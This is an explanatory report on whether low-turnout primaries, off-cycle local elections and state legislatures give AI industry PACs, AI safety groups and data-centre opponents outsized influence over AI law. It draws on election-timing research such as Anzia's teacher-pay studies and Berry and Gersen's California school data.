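# Low-Turnout Elections and State Legislatures as Venues for AI Policy Advocacy

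## Where few people vote, and who competes there over AI

In the United States, Congress, fifty state legislatures and thousands of counties and cities make law on artificial intelligence (AI), and turnout in the elections that choose their members varies widely. Almost two-thirds of eligible Americans vote for president, while a town election in September may draw one registered voter in twelve. Since 2025, AI companies, their investors, campaigners for stricter rules and residents who object to data centres (buildings that house the computers AI runs on) have competed to shape AI law. A good part of their effort has gone into primaries, statehouses and county meetings that most people ignore. Does the same effort bring more influence over AI law where few people take part?

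Leverage is the change in an outcome that a given effort produces. It is outsized when the same effort would produce much less change in a high-turnout election. A low-turnout venue is a place where voters or lawmakers choose officeholders or policy while few of the people affected vote or follow what happens.

### Few ballots, little knowledge, little scrutiny

That second definition is deliberately loose, because it covers three conditions that people often run together.

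Turnout is often low in primaries, special elections and off-cycle elections. A primary picks a party's nominee or, in California's top-two system, the two candidates who go on to November. Special elections fill vacancies between regular elections and tend to draw few voters, as Kamarck, Muchnick and Misetic (2026) observe in *What do special elections mean for the midterm elections?* On-cycle elections share their date with the national elections in November of even years, and off-cycle elections fall at any other time. Elections take place in other months and in odd years too, though many Americans believe that all elections are on-cycle (MIT Election Lab, *Election timing*).

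Another condition is that voters know little about the candidates, which can be true even when turnout is high. A November ballot may list the presidential race first and the state house race a page later. In a 2018 Johns Hopkins University survey, fewer than one in five Americans could name their state legislators. *Election Dates and Voter Knowledge* (Hajnal et al.) describes a common worry that if local elections move to November, races for president or governor will overshadow them, so more people will vote while knowing less about the local candidates. For a long time researchers could hardly test this, because national surveys rarely ask about local candidates.

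The remaining condition is that few people watch lawmaking itself, including committee hearings, amendments, and the closing days of a session. This depends on an issue's salience, meaning how much the public notices and cares about it, rather than on voting.

Groups should win in different ways under each condition. When few people vote, mobilization, or getting people who already agree with a group to vote, should be effective. Selective participation strengthens the effect: as voting takes more effort, those with the most at stake keep voting and others drop out. When people vote but know little, there is more room for persuasion, or changing how people who will vote anyway cast their votes. When few people watch, a group may need neither, only a committee chair who will listen. The danger then is capture, an organized interest's lasting control of a policy against what the wider public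 wants, which goes far beyond a single favourable committee vote.

Voters generally know little about state legislatures, which also get little scrutiny, but turnout in legislative elections is not always low. Nearly all states elect their legislators in November of even years, on the same ballot as Congress; only New Jersey, Virginia, Louisiana and Mississippi use odd years. In the other states, low turnout is mainly an issue in primaries. Evidence that organized groups do well when turnout is low is therefore relevant to state legislative primaries, but it is of little use for understanding what happens to an AI bill in committee, which requires evidence about lobbying.

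### From presidential elections to the September ballot

November turnout has lately been high by American standards. *Big Cities* (Hajnal and Green, 2024) reports that since 1980 it has averaged about 63% of eligible voters in presidential years and 48% in midterms, the congressional elections halfway through a president's term. Turnout in 2026 was the second-highest for a midterm since 1914, according to preliminary University of Florida figures in Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026). The League of Women Voters puts the number of ballots at about 124.3 million, up from roughly 112 million in 2022.

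In the table below, the national estimate of primary turnout is from Ferrer (2026), *Open vs. Closed Primaries*, and the figures for individual states are from East Idaho News' *About 30% of Idaho voters turned out for 2026 primary election* (2026), ABC15's *Arizona primary turnout in 2026 on track to be lowest rate* and The Nevada Independent's *Who voted in Nevada's 2026 primary?*. For local elections with nothing national on the ballot, the table uses the official count in the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *2025 Municipal Elections Turnout*.

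| Election | Turnout | As a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential, 2024 | 63–64% | eligible voters | Hajnal and Green |
| Midterm, 2026 (preliminary) | 49% | eligible voters | Political Wire |
| Idaho primary, 2026 | 30.3% | registered voters | East Idaho News |
| Arizona primary, 2026 (count nearly complete) | about 26% | registered voters | ABC15 |
| Nevada primary, 2026 | about 20% | registered voters | The Nevada Independent |
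| Usual midterm-year primary, all states | about 20% | eligible voters | Ferrer |
| North Carolina municipal elections, 2025, all dates | 17.3% | registered voters | North Carolina State Board of Elections |
| North Carolina municipal elections, September 2025 only | 8.0% | registered voters | North Carolina State Board of Elections |

Turnout figures in the table cannot be compared directly if they use different bases. In *2026 General Election Turnout* (2026), the UF Election Lab estimates eligible voters by subtracting non-citizens and, depending on state law, people with felony convictions from the population aged 18 or over. State offices generally divide by registered voters, a smaller number, which makes turnout look higher. North Carolina's 17% would be even lower as a share of eligible voters.

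The long-run midterm average of 48% needs similar caution, because it probably comes from survey data that overstates turnout. USAFacts gives the same 63% and 48%, and takes them from a Census Bureau survey that asks people whether they voted, which more people say they did than actually did. Turnout for 2022 was 52% in that survey, but ballots cast came to about 46% of eligible voters. An inflated average would explain how a 2026 turnout only one point higher could be the second-highest in more than a century.

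Turnout in local elections depends mostly on when they are held. In *Local Democracy in America*, Marschall and Lappie studied more than 10,000 mayoral races in about 2,500 municipalities. Turnout was about 25 percentage points lower in towns with off-cycle elections than in other towns, whatever their size or location. Nearly half of all the races had only one candidate, so voters in low-turnout elections sometimes have no choice to make.

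### How a safe seat moves the choice to the primary

A safe seat is a district so favourable to one party that its primary in effect decides who holds office. If the Democrat wins 70% of the vote every November, whoever wins the Democratic primary gets the seat. The people who turn out for that primary, months before the general election, in effect choose the representative, so a group that wants to influence the choice has to act then. Once in office, the winner has more to fear from a challenger in the next primary than from the other party.

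Primaries now effectively decide most seats in the House of Representatives. In February 2026 the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates races, called only 18 of the 435 contests toss-ups, and OPB's *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive* (2026) estimated that primaries would effectively decide over 90% of seats. After the primaries, Unite America's *The Primary Problem* estimated that 9.4% of eligible voters had decided 88% of seats. According to Merica's *The midterms are over. Sort of* (2026), Unite America took the 383 seats that forecasters rated uncompetitive and counted the votes in the dominant party's primary wherever it had more than one candidate. By the same method, 10% of eligible voters decided 83% of seats in 2020, and 7% decided 87% in 2024.

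About 22.5 million people voted in the 2026 primaries that Unite America counted, or roughly 60,000 per settled seat. The November ballots average about 286,000 per district.

These numbers come from Unite America, which campaigns to open primaries to all voters. They rely on ratings, which are forecasts, and a strong national swing can make a seat that looked safe competitive. The method also seems to include seats where the dominant party's candidate had no primary opponent, and it is misleading to say that primary voters chose anyone there. Still, neither problem looks large enough to close the gap between 60,000 and 286,000.

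Primary voters also differ from other voters in age and party affiliation. Ferrer, writing for Unite America but using state records of who voted, finds an average age of 61 among primary voters, 55 among general-election voters and 48 among all eligible voters. People with no party make up 34% of eligible voters but 10% of the typical primary electorate. State law explains part of this gap, since sixteen states keep voters who belong to neither major party out of party primaries, according to Merica. When a state lets unaffiliated voters in, turnout rises by about five points.

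In a crowded primary, even fewer voters choose the winner, because a candidate can win with well under half the vote. Huang and Otis (2026), in *Fewest votes wins*, counted 125 such winners in congressional and statewide primaries in 2026, the most since their organisation, FairVote, began keeping track.

State legislatures have safe districts too. In the parts of Nevada where one party dominates and the primary decides who takes office, "so few people have a voice," Secretary of State Cisco Aguilar told The Nevada Independent.

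### Venue shopping

Low turnout may make a venue attractive, but a group still has to choose it over the others. Political scientists use the term "venue shopping" for choosing where to press a cause according to the chance of winning there. The classic account is *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. They noticed that a small circle of officials and interested parties who agree on what an issue is about often controls policy on it for years. People who lose inside that circle can try to change how the public sees the issue or take it to an institution where different people decide. Each move helps the other, because a new venue brings in people who see the issue differently.

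Civilian nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s and 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission and a sympathetic joint committee of Congress ran nuclear policy. Opponents had no hope of winning there, so they went to licensing hearings, the courts, state regulators and other committees of Congress, where people asked about safety and cost. By the end of the 1970s American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors.

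Advocates can pursue AI law in several venues. Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that the states have led on AI regulation for the past three years while President Trump has pressed for a federal framework. A group that wants strict rules and sees little hope in Congress has reason to turn to the California or New York legislature. A group that dislikes what New York passes has reason to ask Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. Both groups are venue shopping, and low turnout is only one of the factors they weigh.

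### Who is competing

Much of the election money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future began in August 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*. It is modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and has one affiliated committee for Democratic races and another for Republican ones. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and a newer committee, Innovation Council Action, both want a single national framework for AI in place of separate state rules. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, says the framework should include "strong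 guardrails" for children, users and communities, while Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* describes the group's backers as pushing for rapid development and lighter regulation. Those backers own or invest in companies that would have to comply with state laws, and one national law would cost them less than many state laws, especially if it were mild.

The main counterweight is Public First, which dates from November 2025 and was founded by two former members of the House, Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. It too works in both parties, and it supports AI regulation at both federal and state level. Its donors include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic's contribution is restricted to policy education, according to Stan. Anthropic presents its support for regulation as a matter of safety,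 but it also competes with OpenAI, and rules it already follows might burden its rivals more. When Public First backed Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, for a seat in Congress, his opponents argued that Anthropic's ties to the group made him an industry candidate as well.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds its own political committees to influence state elections. It formed two in late summer 2025, one of them only for California, and two in early 2026, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. Meta says it wants state officials who support American AI development and give parents more control over what their children do online. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* attributes the effort to the company's worry about AI rules that differ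 from state to state, and adds that state races are relatively cheap to influence. Meta also has other interests in the states. It is building three AI data centres in Texas, one of the first places where its committees spent money, and state legislatures also regulate social media.

The non-profits that draft and promote AI safety bills are smaller, and some are older. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, while still at school. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, was founded in 2022. Encode and the Center's political arm both sponsored California's 2024 AI safety bill. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that brings a bill to a legislator and often helps to write it. Such groups want the developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Foundations and rich individuals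 pay for most of the work. Open Philanthropy, the funder set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave the Center large early grants. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. The non-profits sell no product, but their budgets depend on donors who share their strong view of how dangerous AI could become. Many people in the industry reject that view.

Residents' groups opposed to data centres formed separately and share no leader or treasury. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted 142 of them in 24 states in early 2025. They rely mostly on members' time and small donations, and they want to stop a particular project, shrink it or attach conditions to it. Their complaints are about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and many members may have no opinion about AI models. Axios reports that the proposed Stratos data centre in Utah became an issue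 in a congressional primary because of its size and water demands. Usually, though, these disputes go before a zoning board or a county commission. Neighbours can speak at the hearings, while people elsewhere who would use the data centre's computing power have no vote and seldom know about them.

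## How low turnout enlarges an organized bloc

The usual explanation of why organized groups gain when few people vote starts with the effort of voting. Sarah Anzia (2011), in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups*, considers a local election that moves off the presidential ballot to a day of its own. Someone already at the polls to choose a president can vote for mayor with almost no extra effort. On a separate day, the same person has to know about the election, learn something about the candidates and make another trip, and many presidential voters decide that the mayor's race is not worth it. People with a lot to gain or lose vote anyway, and many of them belong to organized groups, so group members cast a larger share of the ballots.

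Berry and Gersen explain in *The Timing of Elections* that this selective participation changes the median voter, the person in the middle of the electorate whose preferred candidate tends to win. In a sewer district election, the people who still vote might be the district's employees and new residents who want the sewer lines extended to their street. An official who faithfully follows those voters' wishes may still make decisions far from what most residents would choose. Hartney and Hayes centre their own version of the argument on this gap in *Off-Cycle and Out of Sync*.

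The other half of Anzia's theory is about how a group brings out its supporters. A separate election date makes voting harder for everybody, but the group can make it easier for its likely supporters by telling them the date and the polling place, describing the candidates and offering a ride. The votes gained this way are also more likely to decide a low-turnout race. Anzia compares 500 extra supporters in a race with 10,000 ballots and in one with 40,000. Suppose the other voters favour the opposing candidate by 52% to 48% in both. That candidate leads by 400 votes in the smaller race, so the 500 extra votes overturn the lead. In the larger race the lead is 1,600 votes, and the 500 do not change the result.

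A group with this kind of strength can influence policy before anyone votes. Candidates may adopt its positions, and people who disagree with it may decide not to run. Officials who were never its allies may give way because they expect it to campaign against them, and that threat is more serious when they face re-election off-cycle.

### The arithmetic of a bloc

The effect on the make-up of the electorate is easy to calculate. Let b be the bloc's share of eligible voters, t_b the bloc's turnout and t_o the turnout of everyone else. The bloc's share of the votes cast, s, is then

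s = b·t_b / (b·t_b + (1 − b)·t_o)

A bloc that makes up 3% of eligible voters and always has 60% turnout casts about 3.6% of the ballots when half of everyone else votes, and about 15.7% when only a tenth of everyone else does. Its share grows without new members or extra effort. The table adds two cases in between, and the last column gives the share of all other votes that a rival would need to tie with a candidate whom the whole bloc supports.

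| Turnout of everyone else | Bloc's share of votes cast | Share of other votes a rival needs to tie |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6% | 51.9% |
| 30% | 5.8% | 53.1% |
| 20% | 8.5% | 54.6% |
| 10% | 15.7% | 59.3% |

A 3% bloc would have a modest advantage in a midterm-year primary, where 20% turnout is typical, and a larger one in stand-alone local elections, where turnout is usually lower.

Dividing s by 1 − s gives (b / (1 − b)) × (t_b / t_o), so for a bloc of a given size, only the ratio of the two turnout rates matters. If the bloc's turnout fell from 60% to 12% while everyone else's fell from 50% to 10%, its share would remain at 3.6%. Low turnout therefore doesn't increase a group's share if its members' turnout falls by the same proportion as everyone else's.

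School elections in California show how wide the turnout gap can be between school employees and registered voters as a whole. The political scientist Terry Moe matched the names of school employees to voting records and described the results in Education Next's *The Union Label on the Ballot Box*. In the Charter Oak district in 1997, 7% of registered voters took part in the school board election, compared with 46% of the teachers and 41% of the other district employees who lived there. Together the two groups of employees cast 108 ballots, and the winning candidate with the fewest votes finished 89 votes ahead of the loser.

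Moe's figures imply that these employees were about 1% of the district's registered voters and cast about 6% of the ballots. Had they voted at the 7% rate of everyone else, they would have cast roughly 18 ballots, so their higher turnout added about 90. Those extra ballots were just enough to cover the margin, and only if all of them went to the same candidate. Moe does not expect employees to be so united, but adds that their friends and relatives probably added votes for the union side. Margins this small are common. Across 245 California districts, Moe estimates that the median gap between the weakest winner and the strongest loser was about 3%.

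### What a group needs

Anzia's theory covers more than school boards. The dominant group in a town could be a chamber of commerce, a public employees' organisation, a developers' association or an environmental group, and the theory should also apply to state elections and even primaries. But it depends on several conditions that the unions in Moe's study mostly met.

One condition is that the group has members who can vote in the election, so the number living inside the district matters much more than total membership. Many teachers could not vote because they lived outside the district that employed them. Across Moe's nine districts, the share of teachers living where they worked ranged from 8% to 55%. In Charter Oak it was 22%, which left 77 potential voters out of 350 teachers.

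Members must also feel that they have something at stake. Moe tested this by looking at teachers who lived in one district and worked in another. In Claremont in 1997, 57% of the teachers who both lived and worked there voted, compared with 23% of those who lived there but worked elsewhere and 18% of all registered voters. The teachers who worked elsewhere voted at a rate not far above the average, even though teachers are better educated than the average voter and presumably care about schools. Moe attributes the gap between the two groups of teachers mainly to self-interest. Part of it may be due to the local union reminding its own members to vote, and Moe had no data that could separate the two explanations.

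The last condition is that the group has no equally organized rival. In the 2012 dissertation *Election timing and the political influence of the organized*, Anzia argues that the groups that gain most want policies with concentrated benefits and widely spread costs, and face little organized competition. Teachers' pay fits well because a raise matters a great deal to each teacher and costs each taxpayer little. Two groups with compatible aims can both gain from low turnout, and they gain more if they coordinate. When their aims conflict, the group with more members, more resources and better organization has the advantage.

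Opposition between blocs therefore does not always cancel the effect, because low turnout magnifies any existing difference in organization. Suppose two opposed blocs each make up 3% of eligible voters and everyone else splits evenly between the two candidates. If 60% of each bloc votes, neither has an advantage at any level of turnout. If 60% of one bloc and 30% of the other vote, the first bloc's candidate leads by 1.8 points when half of everyone else votes and by 7.4 points when a tenth does.

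Berry and Gersen give two reasons to doubt that any of this affects policy. Residents and businesses can leave a place whose policies they dislike, so competition between local governments may keep policy near what residents want regardless of who votes. Voters may also want the same things as non-voters, as a long line of political science research has suggested, in which case turnout matters little. Later studies have nonetheless found effects on policy, including *The Election Timing Effect* (Anzia 2012). But the second objection is still serious for any group whose views most people already share, because selective participation helps a group to the extent that the people who stay home disagree with it.

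### AI groups as voting blocs

Unite America's 2026 primary figures imply an average of roughly 550,000 eligible voters per congressional district, so an AI group would need about 16,500 members in a single district to form a 3% bloc. In a rural county with 20,000 eligible voters, it would need 600.

AI companies have far fewer than 16,500 employees in most districts, and their employees do not vote as their executives would like. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a backer of Leading the Future, wanted Alex Bores to lose his June primary in New York. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI's largest political donors among its employees had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him. Anthropic's staff and executives agreed with each other, but both companies are based in San Francisco, where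 employees could donate to a New York candidate but not vote for him. The companies also have many customers, but paying for a chatbot gives people little reason to turn out for its maker's preferred candidate.

AI safety groups have a different difficulty, which is that many people agree with them but few feel strongly enough to act. Writing for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) notes in *Feel powerless about AI risk* that large majorities in the United States already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but concedes that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them." Wiblin wants more people to campaign on AI and has no obvious reason to understate their commitment. Low turnout rewards views that a small group holds strongly, and this is nearly the opposite. Supporters of AI safety are among those who stay home when voting becomes harder, and their absence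 gives the safety groups no special advantage, because most of the remaining voters may hold the same view. High turnout might serve these groups better.

The organizations that could turn agreement into votes are small. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, describes grassroots groups as "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the AI safety field. The post is an appeal for money by the founder of one such group, so it may overstate the problem, but it is consistent with how the larger groups operate. The Center for AI Safety is collecting signatures through Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge promoted by online video creators who together claim more than 300 million subscribers. People can sign from almost any country, and the Center plans to deliver the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Signers are asked for a postal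 code, which would allow the Center to sort American supporters by district. That would be a first step towards a voting bloc, but the signers would still be far less organized than union members whose colleagues call them on election day.

Unions could supply the missing members. The American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA are among the supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI. Anzia's point about compatible groups suggests that such an alliance could help a good deal in a low-turnout election. But an endorsement takes a union little effort, while calling members and driving them to the polls takes effort that it could put into winning better pay. The teachers Moe studied turned out much more for their own employer's board elections than for a neighbouring board's. Unions seem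 most likely to make the effort where AI threatens their members' work directly, as it does for actors whose voices and faces a company can copy.

Residents near a proposed data centre come closest to meeting the theory's conditions. They live in the district, unlike most of Charter Oak's teachers, who could not vote there because they lived elsewhere. They also expect the project's burdens to fall especially on them. Anzia notes that people with a large stake, such as homeowners in municipal elections, can make up more of a low-turnout electorate without belonging to any organization. In a county with 20,000 eligible voters, if 600 angry neighbours voted at 60% and everyone else at 10%, the neighbours would cast 360 of about 2,300 ballots.

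Several things could weaken even this case. Many county officials are elected in November. Drawing on Anzia's research, Hartney and Hayes count only nine states that require off-year elections for county offices, against 21 that require off-cycle elections for municipal governments. Residents fighting a county commission may therefore find low turnout only in the primary. They also have rivals, such as a local construction union that may want the jobs or a developer that can pay for a campaign. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Leading the Future has set up a super PAC to support data centres, Building the Future, which spent $400,000 on behalf of a candidate in South Carolina. The residents may end up like Anzia's homeowners, whose high turnout reduces the dominant group's advantage where the two groups' wishes conflict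 but doesn't necessarily give the homeowners control.

Anzia's theory in its original form therefore fits the residents better than it fits either AI lobby. The lobbies lack voting members in most districts, and they oppose each other. Leading the Future began with more than $100 million, but Hashim and Irwin report that by October 2026 it had gone a quarter without new donations, while safety PACs had become major funders. Any advantage the lobbies have in low-turnout venues has to come from money or expertise.

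Anzia suggests that paid persuasion might be cheaper in off-cycle elections because a campaign has fewer likely voters to reach and fewer rival campaigns competing for their attention. But those voters may also hold firmer opinions, and Anzia leaves the net effect open. Congressional primaries probably don't offer the full benefit of off-cycle timing. In testing the theory, Anzia counted school elections held on the same day as a national primary as on-cycle, partly because parties and interest groups campaign so heavily on those days.

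Expertise matters mostly after the election. Berry and Gersen liken low-turnout elections to a legislature's reliance on specialized committees, which may produce better-informed decisions but also lets the specialists serve their own interests. Lawmakers who depend on an AI company or a safety organization to explain a technical bill take the same risk, whatever the turnout was when they were elected.

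## What changed when governments moved their elections

When a government changes the date of an election, turnout may double or halve while nearly everything else stays the same, including the offices, the residents, and what organized groups want. Election dates are therefore a good test of whether low turnout helps those groups. Most researchers have run the test on school boards, where the teachers' union is usually the strongest group and always wants higher pay. If low turnout does help organized groups, boards chosen in low-turnout, off-cycle elections should pay teachers more.

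### Higher pay and boards out of step with residents

In 2011 Anzia compared teacher pay in 672 school districts in eight states that had both on-cycle and off-cycle boards. Anzia compared districts only with others in the same state, because states differ in school finance, union strength and other things that affect pay. The analysis also controlled for each district's size, income, location, racial make-up and share of funding from the state. New teachers with a bachelor's degree earned 1.5% more in off-cycle districts. Teachers with a master's degree and ten years' experience earned 3.8% more, and those at the top of the scale earned 4.2% more, about $3,000 a year in California. Unions tend to do the most for senior members, so union influence would produce a premium that rises with seniority.

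Other causes could also produce these gaps. Before Anzia controlled for differences between districts, the gaps were about 50% larger, at 2.3%, 5.6% and 6.1%. Size, wealth and the other measured differences therefore explained about a third of the raw gap, and unmeasured differences might explain more. The sample was also uneven, with 110 of the 161 off-cycle districts in California and Minnesota, five in Tennessee and three in North Carolina.

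Minnesota collects school election results centrally, so Anzia could measure turnout directly. In the 62 districts that voted in November 2007, median turnout was 13% of registered voters, 23 points lower than in the 176 districts that voted alongside the 2006 midterms. The 2007 districts paid about 2% more. The relationship between turnout and pay was strongest where turnout was already low. A fall in turnout from 10% to 5% was associated with a 0.7% rise in average pay, and a fall from 30% to 25% with a 0.3% rise. Above 28% turnout, Anzia could not distinguish the effect from zero.

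Off-cycle districts may pay teachers more simply because the people who vote off-cycle are richer and like spending money on schools. To test this, Anzia looked at superintendents, who run the districts and seldom belong to unions, and found that off-cycle districts in Minnesota paid them no more than on-cycle districts did. But the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a 2% premium like the one teachers received.

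A harder problem is that districts do not get their election dates by chance. Unions lobby for off-cycle elections, and a strong union might win both the date and the higher pay. The gaps barely changed when Anzia adjusted for the share of teachers who belonged to the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, but Anzia concedes that this measure is crude. The off-cycle premium also did not grow with union membership, though one might expect it to if unions caused it. Anzia treats the lobbying as evidence that the date matters, since a union with limited resources would be unlikely to spend them on a date that made no difference. That is a fair reason to think unions expect to gain, but it does not show how much they gain.

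Under a law that Texas passed in 2006, roughly one school district in five had to start electing its board alongside national offices, so these boards did not choose their new dates to suit themselves or their unions. Anzia matched these districts with similar ones, compared each with its own past, and found that the boards gave teachers significantly smaller raises after the move.

Hartney and Hayes looked beyond pay and asked whether school board members hold the same views as the people they represent. They compared California board members' ratings of their own fiscal views, from a 2005–06 survey, with party registration in 214 districts. With on-cycle elections, the chance of a conservative board majority was 47% in a district where Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 10 points and 74% in one where Republicans led by 10, a difference of 27 points. With off-cycle elections, the difference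 was only 11 points.

Hartney and Hayes found a sharper contrast on charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently and which teachers' unions generally oppose. In a 2018 survey, support for more charter schools among board members elected on-cycle rose from 17% to 42% as local support for a pro-charter candidate for state office rose from 40% to 60%, but it did not rise among members elected off-cycle. They also found that in conservative districts, very liberal candidates were 34 points less likely to win than very conservative ones in on-cycle elections, and 17 points more likely in off-cycle elections.

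These differences are large, but they come from comparing one district with another. Hartney and Hayes had hoped to follow districts that changed their election dates, but too few of them answered the second survey. Communities that vote on-cycle may differ from others in ways that also make their boards more representative.

*Off-Cycle and Off Center* (Dynes, Hartney and Hayes, 2021) found a narrower effect in 1,600 large cities. Off-cycle elections weakened the link between policy and residents' views on issues where an active, organized group wanted something different from the typical resident, as we should expect if participation is selective. For example, among cities with conservative residents, those that elected their governments off-cycle spent more on city workers than their residents would have preferred.

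### The pay gap that came before the change of date

*Election Timing and Public Policy* (Berry and Gersen, 2011) follows the same California school districts over time, using a change in state law that gave them a choice of election date. Until 1986, all the state's school boards were elected in odd years. The legislature then allowed them to move to even years, mainly to save money and raise turnout, and by 2008 about two-thirds had done so. In more than 4,000 November elections, median turnout was 13% of voting-age residents in odd years and 33% in even years.

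Berry and Gersen looked at what districts paid a teacher ten steps up the salary scale. Their figures include 1987, the last year before any district could move its elections. Amounts below are in 2008 dollars.

| | Pay in 1987 | Average pay, 1999–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Districts that stayed in odd years | $62,516 | $63,433 |
| Districts that moved to even years | $60,517 | $60,845 |
| Gap | $1,999 | $2,588 |

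The later gap of about 4% is close to what Anzia found, but about three-quarters of it already existed in 1987, when every board in the state faced off-cycle elections. The change of date can account only for the growth in the gap, which was $589, or just under 1% of a salary. Someone with only the later figures might attribute the whole gap to election dates. The gap also shrank in the regressions, from 4% to 2% after controlling for differences such as size and local wages, and to 1% after also controlling for what each district had paid in 1987.

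Even the 1% might be too high, because districts chose whether to move, and a board keen to save money on elections might also have been keen to hold down pay. Berry and Gersen therefore looked for something that affected whether a district moved but had no direct effect on what it paid. They used the number of elected offices each county had in 1987, which was a good predictor of which districts moved. Each county's board of supervisors had to approve a district's move, and some refused because the November ballot was already crowded. When Berry and Gersen used only the differences in timing that came from crowded ballots, their estimate of the effect on pay was zero.

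They consider this their most persuasive result, but it depends on crowded ballots having no other connection with pay. It is also imprecise, with plausible values ranging from a 3% cut to a 3% rise. It is therefore compatible with no effect, with the 1% from their other comparison and with Anzia's estimate for new teachers.

Berry and Gersen also tested whether low turnout produces better school boards, since the people who vote off-cycle may know more about the schools. If it does, test scores should fall after a move to even years. Even-year districts had higher scores, by about seven places on a 100-point ranking, but most of that lead disappeared when Berry and Gersen allowed for differences between pupils. Scores showed no clear change in the 12 districts that changed dates during the study period.

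The effects may be this small partly because officials know that some non-voters will start turning out, even for off-cycle elections, if a board strays too far from what residents want. That limits how generous a board can be to its allies. Berry and Gersen also acknowledge that unions may have won things the study did not measure, such as better tenure terms or working conditions. And California's state government largely sets school budgets, so districts there have less control over their budgets than districts in most states, although they can set teacher pay almost freely.

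### Who turned out for ten thousand school votes

All these studies infer the influence of voters from what officials thought or did, whereas *Election Timing, Electorate Composition, and Policy Outcomes* (Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz, 2018) examines the voters directly. It covers more than 10,000 local ballot measures on school taxes and bonds since 2000 in California, Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin, and links many of them to a commercial voter file. The file records people's ages and uses state licence records to identify anyone who has worked as a teacher, school administrator or licensed support worker. The paper compares measures that the same district put on the ballot at different times.

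The table shows their results for presidential elections, primaries and special elections. For primaries and special elections, it adds their estimated changes to the presidential figures. Texas is missing because districts there put no school votes on primary ballots.

| State and date | Turnout (voting-age residents) | School employees' share of voters | Over-65s' share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
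| California, presidential | 41% | 2.0% | 37% |
| California, primary | 22% | 2.2% | 51% |
| California, special | 18% | 2.3% | 52% |
| Ohio, presidential | 62% | 5.5% | 35% |
| Ohio, primary | 30% | 8.4% | 47% |
| Ohio, special | 26% | 9.2% | 43% |
| Wisconsin, presidential | 64% | 9.7% | 36% |
| Wisconsin, primary | 34% | 12.4% | 43% |
| Wisconsin, special | 29% | 11.8% | 44% |

School employees make up a larger share of voters when turnout falls, as the theory predicts, but the increase is under four percentage points in every state and less than one point in California. Even these figures are probably too high, because the voter file counts people who left teaching years ago, especially in Wisconsin, and people who live in one district and work in another. The average margin was at least eight points in every state, so school employees could rarely have decided the result alone.

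The change in age is much larger. The over-65s' share is somewhat inflated, because the file gives voters' ages when the researchers obtained it, some years after many of the elections. But that error would not explain why the share changes so sharply between election dates. Older voters also seem to have affected results. In California, Ohio and Wisconsin, school taxes and bonds were 10 to 18 percentage points less likely to pass at special elections than at presidential ones. In Texas they were 15 points more likely to pass. Texas freezes a homeowner's school property tax at 65, so older homeowners there can vote for new schools without raising their own school property tax. Districts choose when to put a tax on the ballot, and Kogan and colleagues present the pass rates as suggestive. Still, union power seems an unlikely explanation, because the pattern reverses in the one state of the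 four that shields older homeowners from the increase.

*Off-Cycle and Over-the-Hill* (2018), a summary of the research for general readers from the American Journal of Political Science, suggests that two common beliefs, that low turnout produces a more conservative electorate and that it favours special interests, "may be missing the point."

The voter file is inconclusive because it covers only part of what a union does. It misses teachers' spouses and friends, school employees who need no licence, and any parents the union persuaded to vote. Kogan and colleagues accept that off-cycle districts pay more, and offer two guesses about how older voters could contribute to this when teachers cast so few ballots. Older voters seldom have children in school and may not watch the board closely, which would make it easier for employees to capture. Or, knowing little about the schools, they may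 follow the union's endorsements.

### Cities and counties since 1990

Until recently, researchers had little data on who won local government elections. In a January 2026 draft, *The Electoral and Policy Effects of Election Timing in City and County Governments*, de Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw (2026) compiled data on roughly 50,000 elections for mayor, city council and county legislature between 1990 and 2022, covering 661 medium and large cities and 578 counties. Dozens of cities, including Baltimore, changed the date of their mayoral elections in that time. The researchers compared what happened in places that moved their elections with what would probably have happened there otherwise, estimated from places that had not moved theirs.

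Turnout in mayoral elections more than doubled, rising by about 18 points. In California cities, moving to on-cycle elections also cut the share of voters over 65 by about 15 points and raised the Hispanic share by about four. UC San Diego's *How to double voter turnout and increase representation during local elections* reports a similar but slightly smaller shift towards a more representative electorate in Florida.

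Although the mix of voters changed, the winners were no more liberal or conservative than before, and a small gain for Democrats disappeared after about 2015. De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw point out that older and younger voters differ less politically than people assume. In 2020 exit polls, Joe Biden won 47% of voters over 65 and 52% of those aged 30 to 44, so replacing many older voters with younger ones changes the total very little. Local results did move about four points closer to how the same places voted for president, which gives some support to the idea that on-cycle governments represent residents better.

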